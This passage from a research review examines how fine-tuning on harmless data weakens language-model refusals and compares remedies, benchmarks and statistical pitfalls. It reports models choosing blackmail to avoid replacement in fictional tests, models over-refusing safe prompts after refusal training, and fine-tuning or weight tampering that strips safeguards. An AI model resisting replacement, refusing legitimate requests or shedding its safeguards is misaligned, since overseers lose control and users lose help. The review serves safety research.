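General safety data did not reliably help either. The team added up to 4,000 answers labelled safe, four times the amount of task data, and the rate of bad privacy advice stayed high. Adding the 2,483 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues also did not solve the problem. But 50 good answers to privacy questions brought the rate back to its original level. For equal treatment, 25 good answers on that subject were enough, and for physical safety, between 10 and 50. Showing the model good privacy answers in the prompt also nearly removed the problem. An instruction to pay attention to context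 lowered the rate by at most six points on privacy, and sometimes raised it on the other subjects.

This probably happens because the model represents the two sorts of question similarly, so training on one also changes its response to the other. Bakman and colleagues tested this by subtracting the average representation of the test questions from the model's internal states during training. Misalignment fell substantially in most cases. The models learned the training answers slightly less well, and the method requires knowing the affected subject in advance.

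These experiments probably exaggerate how often the problem occurs by accident, because the team wrote each test question to resemble a training question. Rewording the questions reduced the effect but did not remove it. There is also some evidence that ordinary data can cause the problem. The team selected 391 Dolly examples whose answers involve choosing between options, such as foods for a diet. Models trained on these examples did worse on questions about fairness between groups than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples. When asked how to make a fair hiring decision without age stereotypes, one of the models trained on the selected examples recommended favouring younger applicants.

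Rewriting the training answers would probably not prevent this, because a good rewrite keeps the advice, which is what carries over. Preserving the original model's behaviour could work in principle, because the original models gave good answers about privacy. A developer could ask the original model 50 privacy questions and mix its answers into the training data, without labelling anything as harmful. Nobody has tested this (the team's good answers came from a stronger model), and the developer would still need to know that privacy is the subject at risk. Developers lack test questions from each setting where the learned habit would be wrong.

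### When the starting model never had the behaviour

Some developers want a model to refuse requests that the aligned model usually answers. Replaying the aligned model's own answers would preserve the behaviour they want to change. For the same reason, GR-SAP has to correct unsafe answers before replaying them.

López-Ávila and colleagues wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda but still answer factual questions about politics. It initially refused only 9.5% of the manipulative requests. They used ThinkSafe's procedure to train it on its own refusals of about 40,000 such requests. A single attempt produced no usable refusal for about 20% of the requests. Repeated attempts with firmer instructions reduced that to 0.2%, which kept the hardest cases in the data.

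After four passes, the model refused 84.8% of manipulative political requests. Its average rate of unsafe answers on three general tests also fell, from 26.26% to 0.14%, although the training covered only politics. But it also refused 74% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest that sound dangerous, up from 2% before. The model had largely learned to refuse anything that looked risky. The original ThinkSafe training, which used general harmful and harmless prompts, left about 5.6% of the same model's answers unsafe on comparable tests, with only 1.2% false refusals.

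To teach a narrower rule, the team wrote pairs of harmless and harmful requests on the same subject. In one pair, the harmless request is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy, and the harmful one is for a text condemning the force's actions as malicious. In a separate run, the team added about 5,000 of the harmless requests and used a KL penalty to keep the model's predictions on them close to the original model's. False refusals of new harmless requests from such pairs fell from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of their harmful partners also fell, but only from 91.9% to 87.7%.

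This improvement did not extend to other kinds of false refusal. In another comparison, similar pairs cut false refusals on political questions from 53.0% to 4.6% but left the rate on XSTest unchanged at 13.2%. Harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words did reduce false refusals on XSTest, so each kind of mistake seems to need its own examples. The evidence covers one topic and mostly one model, and XSTest results sometimes differed by eight percentage points between two random seeds.

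An existing detector such as Llama Guard 3 could not have supplied the rule, because its elections category covers false claims about how elections work but not persuasion. The developer has to write down what the model should refuse and what it should answer, then collect examples of both and find a way to check the answers. The choice of where to draw the line is partly political, since many people would consider harsh criticism of a border agency legitimate.

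### Teaching the reasons behind a policy

Even when a policy is clear, developers still have to decide how to teach it to the model. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail to avoid being replaced. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in *Teaching Claude Why* and concluded that the safety training had a gap, because it consisted almost entirely of conversations, while in the tests the model acted alone with tools such as email.

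The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas much like those in the tests, with answers in which the assistant behaved well. They then tried answers that also explained the ethical reasons for that behaviour. In a third dataset, which was much less like the tests, a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The last column averages the results of three tests, on blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

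| Training data | Size | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good choices | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good choices with reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as the best direct practice data with about a 28th of the text, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. To prepare the advice, Claude rewrote each answer while consulting the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, harmful choices stayed at 19%. The procedure resembles self-distillation, but the model rewrites its answer to fit a policy instead of a reference answer.

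The team also trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well, before teaching it to hold conversations. This cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents remained after later reinforcement learning.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in open models. Training on documents that explained a policy, followed by example conversations, cut harmful choices in similar tests from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Training on example conversations with written reasoning, but no documents, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%. With far more conversations, the gap between the two methods nearly closed for Qwen3-32B.

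They also showed why examples alone may not be enough. They trained two copies of a model on the same statements of preference between cheeses, after first training each copy on documents that explained the preferences differently. The copy trained on documents about affordability went on to prefer cheaper things in art and transport. The other copy's documents said the preferences reflected American values, and it became more pro-American in its political opinions. The cheese examples fitted both explanations, just as advice to keep research data fits both a rule about research and a habit of keeping everything. Documents explaining the difference might therefore reduce context confusion, though neither team tested this.

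The documents ran to tens of millions of tokens and went into base models, so this approach is more practical for companies that build models than for customers who fine-tune them. A customer could more easily use a small set of advice conversations. Both need a written policy that gives reasons, and tests that differ from the training examples. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the blackmail tests, and the model almost stopped choosing blackmail in those tests. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first production model trained with the newer methods.

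## Which results hold across models, tasks and safety tests

A remedy can work on one model and fail on another, and even on the same model, two safety tests can give opposite results. Some disagreements between studies may therefore come from how they measured safety rather than from the remedies.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran one of the broadest checks. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on five harmless datasets: Alpaca, GSM8K's maths problems, two sets of science questions (ARC and Science10k) and BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. For each pairing of model and dataset, they tried four LoRA settings, combining two ranks with two choices of which layers to train, and saved the model after each of five epochs. They tested these 400 models on 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections and used Llama Guard 3 to classify each answer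 as harmful or not. For the models trained on Alpaca, they also used SORRY-Bench's judge, which assesses whether an answer helps with the request.

### When the answer is a single letter

ARC's target answers are single letters and BoolQ's are "True" or "False". Some models overfit to this format and answered every prompt in it. After training on BoolQ, Llama-3.1-8B replied "FALSE" to a user who wanted help destroying the evidence of a murder.

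After training on ARC, Qwen3-8B's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 35.8%, and Qwen3-4B's from 27.0% to 48.7%. Some of that rise reflects a loss of coherence rather than a loss of safety. Llama Guard judged many replies unsafe when they were only a stray letter, probably because its training data contained nothing like them. A judge that looks for compliance could make the opposite mistake and count a broken model as safe.

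Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of the answers, which is how unpredictable the text is to another language model. If perplexity is high, the safety score may mean little. They also suggest rewriting the harmful requests in the format of the task, such as multiple choice, since a model that can only answer with a letter could still pick a harmful option.

### Refusing is not the same as being harmless

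On Alpaca, where the models still wrote ordinary sentences, the two judges' scores differed because a model can respond to a harmful request without giving harmful content. Compliance rates were therefore generally higher than harmfulness rates. The two scores were closer for larger models. For Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness sometimes fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose.

Compliance scores can miss large differences in how toxic two answers are. Fraser and colleagues asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use on a relative at dinner. The Llama model produced a harmless sentence about the economy, and the Mistral model produced a list of slurs. SORRY-Bench's judge counted both as compliance, but a toxicity detector scored the Llama answer 0.04 out of 1 and the Mistral answer 0.90.

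Whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less safe can also depend on the test prompts. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was much safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench's prompts but less safe on another set in the same collection.

In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, safety generally fell in the first epoch or two of fine-tuning and then recovered. By the fifth epoch, both 8B models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and Qwen3-4B, which started with a high rate of harmful answers, was safer. Only Llama-3.2-1B ended up less safe on average. The team doesn't know why safety recovered.

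Fraser and colleagues saw no recovery over five epochs, but they measured compliance rather than harmfulness. Their training was also much gentler. Their five epochs took about 1,140 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002, whereas a single epoch on Alpaca in the later study took about 800 steps at ten times that rate. The recovery that began in the later study's third epoch might therefore never have begun in theirs. Whatever explains the difference, relying on extra epochs to restore refusals would be unwise.

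### How much of a difference is chance?

A model's answers depend partly on chance. At each step the probability of a token is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is its raw score and T is the temperature, a setting chosen by whoever runs the model. At a temperature of 0 the model always takes the most probable token. Suppose a model has only two ways to open its answer to a harmful request, and at a temperature of 1 it refuses 70% of the time and complies 30% of the time. At a temperature of 0 it never complies, while at 0.7 it complies about 23% of the time. If the two percentages at a temperature of 1 were swapped, raising the temperature from 0 would make the model safer.

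Fraser and colleagues tested their models at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The Llama models complied with harmful requests more often on average at the higher temperature, but the Mistral models showed no clear difference. Scores also varied between repeated runs of the same model at 0.7, generally more after fine-tuning. One model scolded the user for a racist request in one run and fulfilled it in another.

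The number of prompts sets a further limit. If p is the measured ASR and n the number of prompts, the standard error is

√[p(1 − p)/n].

For an ASR of 5% on 100 prompts, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/100), or 2.2 percentage points. On 500 prompts it is 1.0 point. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for the true rate behind such a result, using the Wilson formula, which works better than adding and subtracting two standard errors when rates are close to zero. The last column shows roughly how far apart two models with ASRs near 5% must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

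| Prompts | Standard error | Likely range of the true ASR | Gap needed between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 points | 2.2–11.2% | 6.0 points |
| 500 | 1.0 point | 3.4–7.3% | 2.7 points |
| 1,840 | 0.5 points | 4.1–6.1% | 1.4 points |

If none of 100 harmful prompts succeeds, the true attack success rate (ASR) could still be up to about 3%. Testing two models on the same prompts usually reduces the difference in ASR needed to tell them apart, because some requests are harder for every model to refuse.

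These ranges account only for the choice of prompts, not for the random seed used in training, which changed compliance by up to 26 points in experiments by Cao and colleagues. Only more training runs can reduce the uncertainty from the seed.

### SafeLoRA at similar accuracy

SafeLoRA, which projects the parts of a LoRA update that look dangerous, is a good test of how much these problems matter. For each model and task, Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the most accurate model from ordinary LoRA, across all settings and epochs, with the most accurate one from SafeLoRA. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful answers.

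| Task and method | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, LoRA | 35.8 / 11.2% | 68.5 / 6.9% | 72.8 / 8.5% | 76.8 / 7.0% |
| GSM8K, SafeLoRA | 32.7 / 7.2% | 67.8 / 3.2% | 79.1 / 6.9% | 81.6 / 5.9% |
| Science10k, LoRA | 55.4 / 10.8% | 74.1 / 3.6% | 75.3 / 14.2% | 77.7 / 5.7% |
| Science10k, SafeLoRA | 47.4 / 8.3% | 69.9 / 6.7% | 76.8 / 8.3% | 75.9 / 9.7% |
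| BoolQ, LoRA | 87.3 / 17.1% | 90.8 / 7.8% | 90.1 / 5.2% | 91.3 / 7.1% |
| BoolQ, SafeLoRA | 86.6 / 17.1% | 90.7 / 10.0% | 89.9 / 5.2% | 90.9 / 8.2% |
| ARC, LoRA | 68.6 / 10.7% | 85.6 / 6.5% | 86.9 / 48.7% | 91.0 / 35.8% |
| ARC, SafeLoRA | 67.6 / 4.8% | 85.6 / 5.2% | 85.9 / 5.8% | 91.8 / 18.6% |

On maths, SafeLoRA more than halved Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers with almost no loss of accuracy. On Science10k, it made both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B less safe and less accurate. It did not improve safety on BoolQ. The largest improvement in the table, for Qwen3-4B on ARC, is also the least trustworthy, because SafeLoRA made the answers more coherent, which left fewer stray letters for Llama Guard to misclassify.

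How researchers choose which model to report can matter more than the method. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose the safest SafeLoRA model instead of the most accurate, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers after maths training fell only a little further, to 2.5%. Its accuracy fell to 49.7%, erasing 83% of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning.

### Different models and languages

Individual scores are noisy, but harmless data can weaken refusals across many models and datasets. General damage to the model doesn't fully explain this effect. Guo and colleagues taught models two other skills, answering science questions and recalling news articles, then trained them on the same 100 Alpaca examples that had broken their refusals. Both skills declined much less than safety did.

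But the size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on the model. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* provides the clearest evidence. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 1,000 harmless training examples in English and translate them into eight other languages. They then fine-tuned two sizes each of Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3 with three random seeds, and tested each model on SORRY-Bench's 440 requests, both in English and in the language of its training data. Native speakers checked the translated requests. The table shows compliance for the smallest model in each family, before and after one epoch.

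| Model and training language | English requests | Requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, English | 30.2 → 65.5% | same test |
| Gemma-3-1B, Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0% | 17.7 → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B, Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8% | 16.6 → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, English | 34.5 → 38.4% | same test |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5% | 13.2 → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5% | 23.0 → 13.7% |
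| Qwen3-0.6B, English | 83.2 → 69.8% | same test |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5% | 65.7 → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5% | 42.3 → 4.8% |

Compliance with harmful requests more than doubled in Gemma and fell in Qwen on the same data. However, the smallest Qwen model also became less willing to answer harmless requests, which suggests that the training had damaged it. With five epochs instead of one, compliance often fell to zero across the models because they had stopped working properly, so ASR alone would make these models look like the safest in the study.

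These runs used a strong LoRA setting. With the update scaled down to a quarter of its size, compliance with English requests in Gemma-3-1B rose only to 37–45%, so the strong setting caused much of the damage.

English tests can miss damage in other languages. Gemma-3-4B became somewhat less compliant in English after most of the non-English training, but after training in Portuguese it complied with four times as many Portuguese requests as before. Across all the models, about two-thirds of tests in the training language showed a larger rise in compliance than the usual English-only experiment. The Irish results are weaker evidence because reviewers found 17% of sampled Irish training examples inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language.

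The same split appeared in a smaller experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, with more compliance in Llama and less in Qwen. But not all Qwen models behave this way. An older one, Qwen2.5-7B, lost most of its refusals in the tests by Guo and colleagues.

Results on open models may not hold for hosted services either. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service in 2025, the model complied with fewer harmful requests than before. OpenAI's training log listed a safety evaluation, and the team suspected that additional safeguards were in place. During the tests, OpenAI also warned them that their account had broken its rules on political campaigning, so they dropped ten of the 440 prompts from later runs. Such an experiment measures the model together with the provider's safeguards, which the provider can change at any time.

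### What happened when other teams tested the remedies

Researchers seldom test their defences in the same way. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, found that over 60% of 24 defences from the preceding year had been tested with a combination of datasets used for no other defence. Their toolkit runs different defences on the same data with the same tests. They tried it on Llama-2-7B-Chat with seven tasks, using harmless data, then data with 5% and 30% harmful examples.

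Lisa, which alternates between safety data and task data, was the worst of the methods compared on harmless data but the best when 30% of the examples were harmful. On harmless data, its attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench was up to 39%, while ordinary LoRA and Vaccine stayed between 12% and 25%. With 30% harmful examples, its ASR on Alpaca, for instance, was 18.6%, compared with 38.5% for both of the others. ASR here counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, but the methods ranked in the same order when GPT-4o-mini rated harmfulness.

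Lisa has also done well on contaminated data in several other comparisons, though often because it learned little of the task. Hossain and colleagues report scores for general knowledge and conversation, which barely differed between methods and would not show whether Lisa had learned the task. In their study, Vaccine did no worse than ordinary LoRA on harmless data, but it failed badly in the workshop study. This is probably because Hossain and colleagues used Vaccine during the original safety training, as its inventors intended, while the workshop study used it during fine-tuning.

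A larger successor, *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests whether safety survives when someone changes an open model's weights or internal states. It covers 21 models and nine kinds of tampering, two of which are fine-tuning on harmless data. For each model and method, the team tried up to 40 training settings and selected the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. The figures are therefore worst cases, not typical runs. The safety score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means fully and convincingly harmful answers.

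Every model reached at least 0.74. The team also rebuilt seven defences that harden a model before its release and applied each to three models. Four, including Booster, left the average score under malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A fifth, TAR, lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama model and had no effect on the other two. The last two badly damaged the Llama models' general ability and left most of the harmful answers in place.

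Some of these defences did better against weaker tampering after the team tuned their settings, but a strong result on one model still did not reliably predict the result on another. Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but Llama-3-8B's only from 0.56 to 0.41. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes similar reversals for TAR and RepNoise, where the original conclusions did not hold after changes such as a new random seed, prompt template or learning-rate schedule.

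Different safety tests also agreed only moderately. TamperBench found that rises in its main safety score correlated with rises on three other tests at between 0.54 and 0.71. That is enough agreement to identify a model that has lost most of its refusals, but not to rank two remedies whose scores differ by a few points.

### How widely each remedy has been tested

The table combines all teams' main experiments on each remedy. The last column shows what happened when a team other than the inventors tried the remedy. A dash means a result is unconfirmed, not that it is zero.

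| Method | Models | Fine-tuning tasks | Safety tests | Seeds | Other teams' results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added refusals | Llama 1–3, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5, Mistral; mostly 7–8B | Instructions, maths, code, medical questions | Several | Varies | Depend on which refusals |
| Screening by three models | Phi-3, Qwen3, Gemma 2–3, Llama 3; 4–70B | Instructions, code | HarmBench | – | – |
| Constrained SFT | Llama 2–3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2; 1–9B | Summaries, database queries, maths | HarmBench and others | – | Much weaker |
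| PACT | Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2; 1–9B | News, maths | HarmBench and one other | – | – |
| AsFT | Llama 2–3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Gemma 2; 1–9B | News, maths, film reviews | HarmBench and others | 3 in one re-test | Inconsistent |
| Lisa | Llama 2–3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5; 3–9B | Maths, news, instructions, others | AdvBench, HarmBench, others | 3 in two re-tests | Good only on contaminated data |
| SafeLoRA | Llama 2–3, Qwen3, Qwen3.5; 1–9B | Summaries, maths, science, instructions | Several | 3 in one re-test | Depend on model and task |
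| Rewritten answers | Llama 2, 7B and 13B; Llama 3, 8B | Instructions, maths, code, summaries | AdvBench and one other | – | Good on summaries, no gain on maths; Llama 2 only |
| Model's own answers to general prompts | **No refusal test** | **No refusal test** | **No refusal test** | **None** | **None** |
| Safety prompt only in use | Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 | Maths, medical, reasoning | AdvBench, DirectHarm4, GSM-Danger | – | Weak; contaminated data only |
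| Running average of weights | Llama 2, Qwen2.5, Phi-3; 3–7B | Instructions | AdvBench, WildJailbreak | – | – |
| Merging afterwards | Llama 2–3, Gemma 2, Qwen2 and 2.5; 2–8B | Maths, medical, code, reasoning | HEx-PHI, DirectHarm4 | 3 | Similar, but some task gain lost |

Among the remedies that use no safety labels, merging has the strongest evidence, because two teams got broadly similar results on several model families. The methods that change only the training examples have the least evidence, and there are no refusal tests for mixing in the model's own general answers.

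The effect of rewriting the answers on refusals has been tested only on Llama 2 and Llama 3. Yang and colleagues found that rewriting recovered 54% of the safety lost to maths training on the 13B version of Llama 2 and 28% on the 7B version, but the larger model had lost only about five points. We can infer almost nothing from this experiment about today's models, which have had far more safety training and often reason before they answer.

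Using a safety prompt only after fine-tuning has a similar gap, because its results on harmless data come from 2023 models. Chen and colleagues tried it on newer models, but those had all been trained on contaminated data, a harder problem than the one the method was designed for. The comparison by Entesari and Fazlyab has the same limitation, since half of their training data was harmful.

### What a fair comparison would require

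First, the fine-tuned models should be equally good at the task. A team could train with each remedy at several strengths, plot ASR against task score, and compare the remedies where the scores match. If a remedy never reaches the score of ordinary fine-tuning, the team should report that rather than compare a model that learned the task with one that didn't.

Two baselines are essential. The original model shows how safe the model was before fine-tuning, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same data shows how much safety is lost without a remedy. For remedies that remove examples or take smaller training steps, a useful third baseline is ordinary fine-tuning, reduced until the model learns only as much as it does with the remedy. Without this baseline, a remedy can look effective just because it trains the model less.

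Each comparison needs several seeds, with the same seeds and data for every remedy. Fraser and colleagues paid $37.95 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on Dolly. At that price, ten runs (five seeds, each with and without a remedy) would cost about $380, which is manageable for one small model but adds up quickly over many models and tasks. If money is short, five seeds on one model give firmer evidence about that model than one run on each of five models, though they can't show whether the result holds for other models.

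Two judges should score the answers, one for compliance and one for harmful content, and a person should read a sample of the cases where they disagree. Reading such a sample would have caught the one-letter answers immediately. Some of the prompts should use the task's format and language and be run at the temperature users will get.

The models also need an over-refusal test. Many of the experiments in the table lacked one, including the main experiments on PACT and on safety prompts. The team should choose its settings on one set of harmful prompts and report results on another. Otherwise the best of 20 noisy runs will look like an improvement even if the remedy has no effect.
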